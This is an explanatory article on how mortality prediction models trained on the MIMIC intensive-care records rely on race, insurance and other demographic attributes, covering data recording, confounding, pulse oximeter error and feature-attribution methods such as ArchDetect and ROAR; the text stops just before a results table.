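# Reliance on race and other demographic attributes in clinical prediction models trained on the MIMIC intensive-care data

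## The MIMIC records, the prediction task and the meaning of a demographic shortcut

A clinical prediction model takes in what a hospital has recorded about a patient and returns the probability of some event, often death. Researchers have trained many of these models on MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a public collection of records from one hospital in Boston. The records include blood pressures, laboratory results and each patient's demographic attributes, which here means race, sex, age, marital status, language and type of insurance. Models trained on MIMIC appear to use these attributes. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) reported in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* that mortality models relied on race more for some patient groups than for others. How reliable that finding is depends first on the records.

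### One hospital, two databases

The MIMIC data come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) works with the hospital to prepare them for release. Two generations of the database are in use. MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adult intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012, according to *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2022). *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) lists its contents, which include vital signs, medications, laboratory measurements, notes by care staff, diagnostic codes and survival. The current version of MIMIC-III, 1.4, dates from September 2016.

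MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022 and includes the emergency department as well as the intensive care units (ICUs). The current version, 3.1, dates from October 2024. In *MIMIC-IV*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) count 364,627 people in the database, of whom 141,175 visited only the emergency department. They also count 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people. To protect patients' identities, the team shifted each patient's dates by a random offset and listed everyone over 89 as 91. They left the data uncleaned, including implausible values, so that the database would resemble real hospital records.

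Meng and colleagues finished the experiments for their 2022 study on version 0.4, an early release. According to Johnson and colleagues' release notes, a processing error in that version counted some transfers to ordinary wards as ICU stays, so some of the study's "intensive care" patients were probably not in intensive care. Version 1.0 corrected the error in March 2021.

Much of MIMIC's popularity comes from its accessibility. A researcher who completes a course on handling human data and signs an agreement can download records that most hospitals would not share. Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, found 1,150 research articles on MIMIC-IV from 2021 to 2024, and 46% of them had the word "mortality" in the title. This popularity also leads to more use, because the easiest way to show that a new model beats an old one is to run both on the same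 data.

All the MIMIC data come from one hospital, Beth Israel. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, a study of how MIMIC-IV was built and documented, notes that teaching hospitals tend to have lower mortality than others. The study also cites figures that put various non-white groups' share of Beth Israel's inpatients 45% to 75% below their share of the surrounding community. Testing a MIMIC-III model on MIMIC-IV does not solve this problem, because the two databases share a hospital and several years of admissions.

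Researchers usually compare MIMIC with the eICU Collaborative Research Database. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues assembled it from a remote-monitoring programme run by Philips (*The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database*, 2018). It holds 200,859 ICU stays by 139,367 patients at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, according to *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* (2026). A pattern that appears in both MIMIC and eICU is less likely to be peculiar to Boston.

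### The recorded race field

MIMIC-IV has a single column for race and ethnicity, so a patient who is both Black and Hispanic must appear as one or the other, or under "multiple race/ethnicity". Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* finds only 220 of 223,452 hospitalised patients under that last entry. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) found 33 distinct entries in the emergency data. These range from "White" to national origins such as Dominican, Korean or Cape Verdean, and many have only a few hundred patients.

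Few studies use all 33. Licoppe and colleagues kept the first word of each entry and sorted the results into five groups: White (58.5% of visits), Black (22.4%), Hispanic (8.3%), Asian (4.5%) and Other (6.3%). This rule puts "Portuguese" and "South American" in Other. Brown University groups Portuguese patients with Hispanic ones, while *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records* (2023), which used MIMIC-III, relabelled "South American" as Latino and removed patients whose entry was "other" or unknown. *BOLD* (2024), a dataset that draws on both MIMIC and eICU, has eight categories. The meanings of "Hispanic" and "Other" vary between studies, so results for those groups are harder to compare than results for "White" and "Black", which mean nearly the same thing from study to study.

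Little is known about who fills in the race entry. According to the MIMIC documentation, the column comes from the hospital's admission, discharge and transfer system, and its value may change from one stay to the next. Barlas found no further account of how the hospital collected its demographic data. The entry could reflect the patient's own answer, a relative's answer or a clerk's guess from appearance, and each source would produce different errors. Barlas also objects that the documentation uses "race" in one place and "ethnicity" in another. This matters less, because both words refer to the same entry and the table definition names the column "race". The sex field is also described inconsistently, as the patient's "genotypical sex" in one place and the "administrative gender" in another, though the hospital presumably did not run a genetic test on every patient.

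Missing race entries are easier to count than wrong ones. Brown University's figures list 9,552 hospitalised patients as "unknown", 2,468 as "unable to obtain" and 998 as "patient declined to answer", together about 5.8%. Another 9,391 are listed as "other". Some patients have conflicting entries from different admissions, and for them *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) uses the most frequent entry.

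The closest evidence on errors in recorded race comes from other hospitals. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (2024) compared children's records with the answers of 4,333 parents in three American health systems. Even after the researchers merged categories so that more records would count as correct, as many as one child in five had the wrong race on file in one system, and one in nine in the other two. Rates of missing data also vary. *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity* (2022) found that race was missing for 11.3% of 6.5 million patients in a national collection of COVID-19 records. These rates do not apply directly to adults in a Boston ICU, but they make it hard to believe that MIMIC's entries are free of error.

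Random errors in recorded race would mostly blur the differences between groups. Errors and gaps that correlate with illness are a bigger problem. An unconscious patient cannot answer a question about race, so "unable to obtain" may be a sign of severe illness, and a model could learn to use it that way. Meng and colleagues dropped patients with unclear entries from their analysis of groups, which removes that signal but may also remove some of the sickest patients.

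### Predicting death in hospital

In the standard mortality task, a model uses data from the start of an ICU stay to predict the probability that the patient will die before leaving hospital. Meng and colleagues used the first 24 hours; other versions of the task use 48. They selected each patient's first ICU stay if it lasted between 12 hours and 10 days, averaged every measurement within each hour, and filled gaps with values from neighbouring hours or, if there were none, with the average across the training patients. This gave 43,005 stays, each represented as a grid of 24 hours by 164 features: 122 clinical measurements, 33 flags for other illnesses, 5 demographic features and 4 facts about the admission. They counted a death only if the admissions table recorded a time of death, so a patient who went home and died the next day counted as a survivor. They trained the models on 60% of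 the stays and used 20% each for tuning and testing.

Two details of this set-up limit how far its results apply to a working ICU. First, about 7% of the selected patients died, whereas *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports 11.6% mortality for all ICU stays in version 2.2. The selection rules account for some of the gap, and the misplaced ward patients in version 0.4 may account for more. Second, the illness flags come from diagnostic codes that professional coders assign after reading the signed notes, so a model running live at hour 24 would not yet have all the flags.

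Four measures of accuracy recur in this literature, and an example with ten imaginary patients shows how they differ. A model gave the two patients who died risks of death of 0.8 and 0.3. Of the eight survivors, it gave one a risk of 0.4, another 0.2 and the other six 0.05 each.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives. Two deaths and eight survivors make 16 pairs. The model orders 15 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. In the other pair, it gives the patient who died a score of 0.3 and the survivor 0.4. Random guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

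Recall is the share of deaths that the model flags, and it depends on the alarm threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags one of the two deaths, so recall is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% but adds one false alarm.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, reflects those false alarms through precision, the share of flagged patients who die. As the threshold falls, precision is 1 when the model flags the first patient who dies and 2/3 when it flags the second. The usual step-by-step calculation averages the two, giving 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUPRC of roughly the death rate, which is 0.2 in this example and 0.07 among Meng's patients, so AUPRC is the more demanding measure when deaths are rare. The best model in the 2022 study had an AUROC of 0.955 and an AUPRC of 0.769.

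Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome. The ten predicted risks add up to 2.0 and two patients die, so the model is calibrated on average, but a proper check needs enough patients to compare predicted risk with observed frequency at each level of risk.

If every risk is halved, the patients stay in the same order, so AUROC and AUPRC don't change. But the model now predicts one death instead of two, and at the 0.5 threshold it flags nobody. If the risks were halved for patients of only one race, the AUROC within each race would still be unchanged. Comparing group AUROCs can therefore miss an error that would matter a good deal in patient care.

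### Four claims about race

Reliance is the degree to which a model's output depends on an attribute, whether developers supply the attribute directly or the model infers it from other data. A proxy is a variable that makes the inference possible. Language, for example, can be a proxy for race. Brown University counts 1,750 hospitalised patients whose language is Kabuverdianu, the creole of Cape Verde, and for these patients language gives a model nearly the same information as the race column.

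A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but is not a sound basis for prediction and may fail elsewhere. Barlas cites a study of two large Boston hospitals in which the ordering and timing of laboratory tests were more closely related to survival than the test results were. This is presumably because doctors order tests when they are worried, so a model that relied on the pattern could fail in a hospital where tests follow a fixed schedule. A demographic shortcut is one that involves race or another demographic attribute. A model's reliance on such an attribute can be measured, but deciding whether it is a shortcut also requires judging why the pattern holds and where else it would hold.

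Discussions of race in these models often run together four claims that need different evidence.

Whether race is correlated with the outcome depends on patients and hospitals, and can be checked without a model. In the emergency data of Licoppe and colleagues, 43.4% of visits by White patients ended in hospital admission, compared with 28.6% for Black patients and 25.0% for Hispanic patients. The reason for the difference can't be determined from these rates alone.

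Researchers can test whether race can be inferred from the inputs by training a second model to predict recorded race from the same vital signs or notes. Even if the second model succeeds, the mortality model may not use the information about race in those inputs.

"Reliance" here means that the trained model's output depends on race. One test is to change the race entry, hold every other input fixed and check whether the prediction changes. This test misses reliance through proxies, which a model can have without receiving the race column. A correlation between race and death makes reliance more likely, because training favors whatever reduces error, but it does not guarantee reliance. If the clinical measurements already account for the difference in death rates between groups, the race entry adds no further information and the model can do without it.

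Checking whether a model performs worse for one group means comparing its predictions with outcomes. A model can rely on demographic attributes without showing such a gap. Meng and colleagues judged their models "quite fair across ethnic groups" by AUROC, in the same paper that reports unequal reliance on race. Performance can also be worse for one group without any such reliance, for instance when that group's records have more gaps. A group's low score is not necessarily due to its demographic make-up either. Across the groups in the 2022 study, AUROC fell as mortality rose (a correlation of −0.92), so part of any difference in performance may come from how ill the patients in a group were.

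### When dependence is not a fault

Age is the clearest example of a demographic attribute that a mortality model has good reason to use. Suppose 3 of 100 younger ICU patients and 11 of 100 older ones die, and nothing else in the records distinguishes the two groups. A model that ignores age gives everyone a risk of 7%, which is more than double the younger patients' true risk and well below the older patients'. Meng and colleagues make the same point about age-neutral scores and add that an inflated risk can push doctors towards unnecessary treatment of young patients. In their study's preprint, *MIMIC-IF* (2021), they wrote that leaving age out would harm the models' performance.

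Even so, not all reliance on age is sound. If doctors at one hospital withhold aggressive treatment from the very old more readily than doctors elsewhere, a model trained there will learn those doctors' habits along with their patients' frailty, and its predictions may be less accurate at other hospitals. A model that seems to rely on insurance type may also partly be relying on age, because Medicare, an American public insurance programme, mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

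Race is harder to interpret. Meng and colleagues found it "less intuitive" that a model would use the ethnicity feature more strongly for one group than for another. Barlas notes from the medical literature that racial identity is associated with both social conditions and genetic variation, either of which can affect health. A model that relies on the race entry could be picking up either of these, or something about how the hospital treated its patients.

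## Why race and insurance predict outcomes in these records

Among the 43,005 ICU stays in the 2022 study, 6.6% of White patients died in hospital, as did 5.9% of Black, 5.3% of Hispanic and 8.3% of Asian patients. These rates are calculated from the counts in the study's preprint, *MIMIC-IF*. The differences between these groups are small compared with the death rate among patients whose race the hospital did not know, which was 15.1% for those recorded as "unknown" and 11.6% for those recorded as "unable to obtain". Together, these two entries cover 11% of the patients and 22% of the deaths. Patients with no entry for marital status also had a high death rate, at 17.5%.

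A model could use the race column to improve its predictions even if racial groups did not differ, by treating a missing entry as a sign of severe illness. Meng and colleagues apparently kept patients with unclear race entries in the training data.

Death rates also vary with insurance: 9.3% for Medicare, 6.3% for Medicaid (the American programme for people with low incomes) and 5.9% for everyone else.

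### Age and illness on arrival

Age probably accounts for most of the Medicare figure. Suppose that 4% of patients under 65 die and 10% of those 65 or over, regardless of insurance. If 90% of Medicare patients and 35% of the others are 65 or over, the death rates are 9.4% and 6.1%, close to the real ones. Age is a confounder because it affects both the type of insurance and the risk of death. In this example, a model that has the patient's age would gain nothing from insurance. Meng and colleagues merged Medicare with Medicaid in their group comparisons, so their results for public insurance mix the effects of old age with those of poverty.

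Illness can confound race in the same way. If a disease is more common in one group and the model has no good record of it, the race entry can partly stand in for it. The 33 illness flags in the 2022 study should have limited this, but they were nearly empty, perhaps because the code that created them read only each patient's main diagnosis. They mark high blood pressure in only 0.3% of stays and diabetes in 0.8% (351 stays), whereas *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) reports diabetes in 31% of all ICU patients in MIMIC-IV. The models therefore had little information about chronic disease, and they may have relied on demographic attributes more than they would have with working flags.

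Even correct code can't recover information that a hospital never recorded. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024) note in *Bias in medical AI* that poorer patients receive fewer diagnostic tests and more often get care at several institutions. If a patient's heart failure appears only in another hospital's records, a model will treat that patient as if they never had it.

Many differences in illness stem from differences in living conditions. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a review of how medical formulas use race, describes an analysis of 48,170 participants in a national health survey. Premature mortality was 60% higher among Black people than among White people, and income, education, food security and other social factors accounted for the whole difference. Yang and colleagues cite a similar finding from a review of 47 prostate cancer studies. Black patients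 had higher cancer mortality than White patients in studies that did little to account for social factors, but lower mortality in studies that accounted for them more fully.

In MIMIC, Black patients died slightly less often than White patients, which differs from the national pattern. This may be because the White patients were older, but the published counts don't break down age by race.

### What neighbourhood data added

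If race stands in for living conditions, adding data on those conditions should make race less useful as a predictor. Yang and colleagues took a step towards testing this by linking MIMIC-IV to three public databases on income, education, housing, transport and access to care. They matched each Massachusetts patient's postcode to a county and, to protect privacy, used no data more detailed than county level. They then trained models on 54,380 admissions of at least three days, with and without the added data.

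Adding the county data to the clinical records raised neither the models' AUROC nor their AUPRC. For readmission within 30 days, a model using the structured records had an AUROC of 0.67 with or without the county data. The same comparison in All of Us, a research dataset from more than 35 American hospitals, gave 0.60 in both cases. Models using only the county data had an AUROC below 0.60 on every task.

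Adding county data improved calibration in some cases. For predicting death in hospital, one set of county data cut the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency from 0.11 to 0.03. It also cut the false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model flags, from 9% to 4%, but the model then flagged fewer of the patients who died. Yang and colleagues emphasise benefits for vulnerable groups, but their evidence for these benefits is thin. For Black patients with diabetes, adding county data significantly improved calibration, false positive rate or recall in seven comparisons and significantly worsened one of these measures in seven others.

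The county measures correlated only weakly with recorded race, but they are too coarse to show much about whether race carries information on living conditions. Massachusetts has only 14 counties, and rich and poor residents of Boston are assigned the same values. Data on individual households might give a different result.

The linked data were more useful for checking models. In the readmission task, false positives were more common among Black patients, women, older people, and patients from counties with lower incomes, fewer high-school graduates and more commuting by public transport. Yang and colleagues suggest that patients without cars may have had more trouble getting to care, an explanation that would not have been apparent from a breakdown by race alone.

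### Unequal respiratory support

Race can also predict an outcome because hospitals treat patients differently. Meng and colleagues compared five kinds of respiratory support:

- ordinary supplemental oxygen
- high-flow oxygen
- non-invasive ventilation, usually through a mask
- invasive ventilation through a tube in the windpipe
- support through a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the neck.

For each group, the researchers calculated the share of patients who received each kind of treatment and the average number of hours of treatment, adding separate spells together. Patients with no record of a treatment counted as not having received it. On average, Black patients were less likely to receive treatment and received it for less time. The preprint reports the same for Hispanic patients, whom the 2022 article does not mention in this context. Single patients received less treatment than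 married ones, and older patients received more than younger ones.

These are raw averages, not adjusted for diagnosis or severity, so differences in ventilation between groups could reflect different rates of lung failure or major surgery. The study also excluded ICU stays of over 10 days, which removed many of the patients who spent longest on a ventilator. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate intentional discrimination from "differences caused by other confounders", and they leave causal analysis to future work.

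The closest adjusted analysis, by Gottlieb and colleagues, covers only supplemental oxygen. It included 3,069 patients in MIMIC-IV who had spent at least 12 hours in the ICU before needing any advanced respiratory support. HealthDay (2022) reports that Asian, Black and Hispanic patients received less oxygen than White patients and had higher average readings on the pulse oximeter, the fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen. According to Ganga, in *Health Care Disparities*, race no longer predicted how much oxygen a patient received once the analysis controlled for the difference between those readings and oxygen levels measured in the blood. Staff seem to have been responding to readings that were too high, but the gap in invasive ventilation remains unexplained.

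Unequal treatment matters for a mortality model because its inputs include treatment. Meng and colleagues' features include oxygen flow and several ventilator settings, which normally indicate how ill a patient is. If Black patients receive less support than equally ill White patients, a Black patient will tend to be sicker than a White patient on the same settings, and a model can use recorded race to correct for this.

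### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, by shining red and infrared light through the finger and measuring how much of each the tissue absorbs. In experiments on pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that skin pigment makes the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen. The standard check on a reading is an arterial blood test.

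In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) compared the two measurements for 87,971 hospital visits. Hidden hypoxemia, defined as an oximeter reading of 88% or more when the true saturation was below 88%, occurred in 6.8% of Black patients, 6.0% of Hispanic patients, 4.9% of White patients and 4.8% of Asian patients. The risk reached 5% at a reading of 94% for White patients and 97% for Black and Hispanic patients.

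About 7% of these visits came from MIMIC, 44% from eICU, and the rest from two hospital systems in Atlanta. The comparison also covers only patients who had an arterial test, which doctors ordered in 5.6% of White patients' visits and 2.8% of Black patients'. If Black patients had to look sicker to get the test, the measured gap would be larger than the true one. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* also found a gap among COVID-19 inpatients. Under a different definition, 18.3% of Black, 20.9% of Hispanic and 13.0% of White patients had hidden low oxygen.

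All these studies use recorded race as a substitute for skin tone. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone with a handheld instrument in 903 patients at 24 English ICUs. They tested five oximeters that the National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients for use at home. Depending on the device, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

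Even with an average error of that size, the devices can miss many cases of low oxygen. When true saturation was 92% or lower, they read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on dark skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. Martin and colleagues did not test the bedside monitors that ICUs rely on, so the error in MIMIC may be larger or smaller. But every patient in the study had regular arterial tests, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to differences in who gets tested.

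A Black patient with a pulse oximeter reading of 94% is more likely to have dangerously low oxygen than a White patient with the same reading, so including race in a model helps to interpret it. *Bias in vital signs* found that the readings themselves also carry some information about race. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found too little evidence for firm conclusions about whether harm from this measurement error differs between groups.

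### Severity scores

ICUs use standard scores to summarise how ill a patient is. One of them, SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), adds up points for failing organs, including the lungs. A score that misses hidden hypoxemia will understate the risk of patients who have it.

In Wong and colleagues' data, SOFA seems to miss some of this risk. At the time of the arterial test, White patients with hidden hypoxemia had almost the same average score as those without it (5.27 and 5.22), but 26.1% of them died, compared with 15.0% of those without it. Black patients with hidden hypoxemia had a slightly lower average score than those without it (4.98 and 5.26) but a higher death rate (20.6% and 14.7%). The comparison is rough because the scores cover only the MIMIC and eICU patients, while the death rates cover all the hospitals.

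Hidden hypoxemia would have only a small effect on the death rate of Black patients overall. It affected about two more Black patients than White patients in every hundred, and with an excess death rate of six percentage points, those extra cases would add about 0.1 points. Wong and colleagues did not compare deaths among Black and White patients with the same severity score, so their data leave open whether the scores are miscalibrated by race for other reasons.

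### Outcomes that depend on decisions

Some outcomes, such as hospital admission, are clinical decisions, so the unequal admission rates in MIMIC's emergency data could reflect doctors' judgements as well as patients' illnesses. Cross and colleagues warn that a model trained on such outcomes can perpetuate clinicians' biases.

Death in hospital depends partly on where people die, so it is a less objective outcome than it seems. If families in one group more often took dying relatives home, that group would have fewer hospital deaths with no better survival. Decisions to withdraw life support also affect when and where a patient dies. Meng and colleagues cite two studies as earlier evidence of racial disparities in end-of-life care within MIMIC-III, but one of them is about immigrants in Ontario. Yang and colleagues also predicted death within a year, which doesn't depend on where patients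 die but is still affected by treatment decisions.

### Estimating the risk from the dataset alone

A developer can look for possible shortcuts before training a mortality model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, propose a method called G-AUDIT, which scores each attribute on two quantities. Utility is the amount of information the attribute gives about the outcome:

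MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome Y, in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. The difference between them measures how much the attribute helps predict the outcome. Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input data. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both this difference and its detectability are high.

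The death counts in *MIMIC-IF* give a simple version of utility, without the adjustment for chance that Drenkow and colleagues apply. Uncertainty about death is 0.38 bits. Knowing a patient's insurance reduces it by about 0.003 bits, and knowing the race entry reduces it by about 0.006. Nearly all of the reduction from race comes from patients whose race is unknown, and without them it falls to about 0.0003 bits.

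To estimate detectability, Drenkow and colleagues split the records into several parts. They train a model on all parts but one to predict the attribute, apply it to the remaining part, and repeat until every record has a prediction. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true values. In tasks where the outcome affects the inputs, as a tumour affects a scan, they train separate models for each outcome so that a model can't predict the attribute just by detecting the disease.

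An optional step converts utility into a possible loss of accuracy. Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial column that agrees with the outcome in a chosen share of the records, train a model, and test it on data in which the column always indicates the wrong outcome. The fall in AUROC approximates the largest drop that an attribute with that much utility could cause if it were fully detectable.

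Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to 34,386 patient records from MIMIC-III, using the inputs to the SAPS II severity score. The candidate shortcuts included 11 race entries, five types of insurance, drugs, ventilation and markers for missing data. For some attributes, the worst-case fall in AUROC reached 0.2. The paper singles out missing temperature readings, ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure as highly detectable, but does not single out race or insurance.

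G-AUDIT is more useful for choosing which attributes to test than for determining whether an attribute is a shortcut. Age could score high on both quantities and still be a sound predictor, and Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to domain experts. A low utility score can also be misleading because utility is measured for one attribute at a time. Race alone might be a very weak predictor of death but still be informative when combined with an oximeter reading.

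### Which uses of race are shortcuts

One way to identify a shortcut is to ask whether the pattern would survive a change of hospital, staff or equipment. The link between "unknown" race and death fails this test most clearly, because it depends on when clerks ask about race and could disappear at a hospital that collects the entry differently. Medicare is also a shortcut where it only stands in for age, since the model can use age directly.

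Patterns that come from unequal treatment or doctors' decisions are also shortcuts, and they can be harmful. Suppose a hospital admits Black patients less often than equally ill White patients. A model that learns this pattern will predict admissions accurately at that hospital, and doctors who follow its predictions will continue to admit Black patients less often.

The oximeter case is harder to classify because the error is real, and a model that uses race to correct for it may be more accurate for Black patients than one that doesn't. But race is a crude measure of skin tone, and the size of the error varies between devices, so a correction learned in Boston may be wrong elsewhere. Using race this way is a shortcut, but removing race without fixing the measurement could make predictions worse for the patients whose oxygen levels the oximeter already measures poorly.

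Differences in illness on arrival are the best argument for using race. If one group has more of a disease that the records miss, its higher risk is real, and leaving race out would understate it. But the pattern has to hold outside Boston, and a direct record of the disease would work better than race. The 2022 models lacked a usable record of diabetes, which was marked in fewer than 1% of stays.

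## How attribution methods score a feature, and how the scores were tested on five mortality models

Meng and colleagues used attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction, because a trained neural network's weights do not readily show which inputs it depends on. They applied eleven methods to five mortality models and tested which one best identified the inputs the models needed. ArchDetect, which performed best, ranked several demographic attributes highly. This ranking is a large part of the study's case that mortality models "rely on demographic features".

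### The five models

Each ICU stay is recorded as a grid of 24 hours by 164 features, or 3,936 numbers. Four of the models take the whole grid as input. The fifth, AutoInt, takes a table of 409 columns in which the minimum, maximum and mean over the day replace the hourly measurements.

| Model | How it handles the data | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInt | looks for combinations of columns in the summary table | 0.901 | 0.508 |
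| TCN (temporal convolutional network) | slides filters along the hours | 0.928 | 0.666 |
| LSTM (long short-term memory) | reads the hours in order and carries a memory forward | 0.938 | 0.660 |
| Transformer | compares all the hours using attention, which gives some inputs more weight than others | 0.939 | 0.686 |
| IMV-LSTM | an LSTM that also learns how important each feature and hour is | 0.955 | 0.769 |

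### How the methods calculate a score

A toy model with two inputs shows how the methods differ. The first input is lactate, a blood test that rises in severe illness, on a scale where 0 is normal. The second is a flag that equals 1 if the patient's recorded race is "unknown". The model predicts

risk of death = 0.05 + 0.10 × lactate + 0.05 × lactate × flag

For a patient with a lactate of 2 and a flag of 1, the risk is 35%. With a flag of 0 it would be 25%. In this model, an unknown race raises the risk only when lactate is also raised.

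**Gradients.** The simplest score is the slope of the model's output M with respect to one input xᵢ:

sᵢ = ∂M/∂xᵢ

For this patient the slope is 0.15 for lactate and 0.10 for the flag. The calculation needs no baseline input, but the slope measures the effect of a tiny change, and a race entry can't change by a tiny amount. A variant called SaliencyNoiseTunnel averages the slope over copies of the record with random noise added.

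**Integrated gradients.** This method compares the patient with a baseline input x′, a reference patient who should represent the absence of any signal. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real patient and adds up the slopes on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂M(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A baseline with a lactate of 0 and a flag of 0 has a risk of 5%. Along the line, the slope for lactate averages 0.125 over a distance of 2, which gives 0.25. The slope for the flag averages 0.05 over a distance of 1, which gives 0.05. The two scores add up to 0.30, exactly the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline's. This property is called completeness.

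DeepLIFT produces a similar breakdown with less computation by passing differences in activity back through the network layer by layer. But two networks that compute the same function can receive different DeepLIFT scores, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. GradientShap and DeepLiftShap combine these techniques with several baselines instead of one.

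**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the inputs to the baseline one at a time and averages each input's effect over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ M(S and i) − M(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and M(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. In the toy model, lactate adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after the flag, so its score is the average, 0.25. The flag adds nothing if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its score is 0.05. Both scores happen to match the integrated gradients. With 3,936 inputs there are too many possible sets to evaluate, so Meng and colleagues used Shapley sampling, which uses a limited number of random orders.

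**Ablation, occlusion and permutation.** Feature ablation sets one of a real patient's inputs to its baseline value, leaves the others unchanged and records the change in output. This gives 0.30 for lactate and 0.10 for the flag. The scores add up to 0.40 rather than 0.30 because both include the joint effect. Occlusion does the same to a block of neighbouring inputs. Permutation replaces an input with another patient's value, so it needs no baseline, but the score depends on who the other patients are.

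**ArchDetect.** ArchDetect works in the opposite direction from ablation. It starts with the baseline patient and switches on one real value:

ArchDetectᵢ = [ (M(xᵢ, all else at baseline) − M(x′)) / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ]²

Changing lactate from the baseline's value to the patient's raises the risk from 5% to 25%. Dividing this increase of 0.20 by the distance of 2 and squaring the result gives lactate a score of 0.01. Switching on the race flag alone leaves the risk at 5%, because the baseline's lactate is 0. ArchDetect therefore gives race a score of zero, even though race raises this patient's risk by ten percentage points in this model.

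| Method | Baseline input | Lactate | Race flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | lactate 0, flag 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Shapley values | lactate 0, flag 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ablation | lactate 0, flag 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Permutation | none; values from a patient with lactate 1, flag 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| ArchDetect | lactate 0, flag 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The zero results partly from how Meng and colleagues adapted ArchDetect. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) introduced the method in *How does this interaction affect me?* to find pairs of features that affect the output jointly. The original measures each pair twice, once with all other inputs at baseline and once with them at the patient's real values, and averages the results. The single-feature version keeps only the baseline measurement. In the toy model, averaging both measurements would give the race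 flag a score of 0.005 instead of zero. Leaving out the other measurement could matter for MIMIC if race is informative mainly in combination with an oximeter reading.

Scores also depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline patient had a lactate of 1, the flag's ArchDetect score would rise from zero to 0.0025, with no change to the model or the patient. Meng and colleagues set every input to zero for ArchDetect. For the other methods that need a baseline, they followed an earlier benchmark and drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each input. Such numbers are hard to interpret as a patient. Race occupies a single column in their feature list, so the sequence models presumably received it as a number code, and a value such as 0.37 would not match any race entry. The baseline can also distort comparisons between racial groups.

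### Removing inputs and retraining

Nobody knows which inputs a neural network relies on, so attribution scores can't be checked against known correct answers. One alternative is to delete the inputs a method ranks highest and measure how much worse the model performs.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that researchers must retrain the model after deleting inputs. Otherwise its accuracy may fall simply because it never saw damaged inputs in training. In one experiment, replacing a random 90% of each picture's pixels with a constant cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on the damaged pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the fall came from the pictures' unfamiliar look rather than from lost information.

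They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, four of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made the bad ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

Hooker and colleagues named their procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Meng and colleagues applied it to the sequence models as follows:

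1. Score all 3,936 inputs for each patient and rank them.
2. Replace the top 10% of each patient's inputs with the average value of the same feature in the training set. Do this in both the training and the test data.
3. Retrain the model on the altered training data and measure its AUPRC and AUROC on the altered test data.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%.
5. Plot performance against the share of inputs removed and calculate the area under the curve.

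A small area means that performance dropped sharply early on, so the method had found inputs the model depended on. The baseline is deleting inputs in random order.

### Results of the test

The table gives the areas under the AUPRC curves for some of the methods. Lower is better. AutoInt has no results for the gradient methods because it provides no gradient for categorical features such as race.

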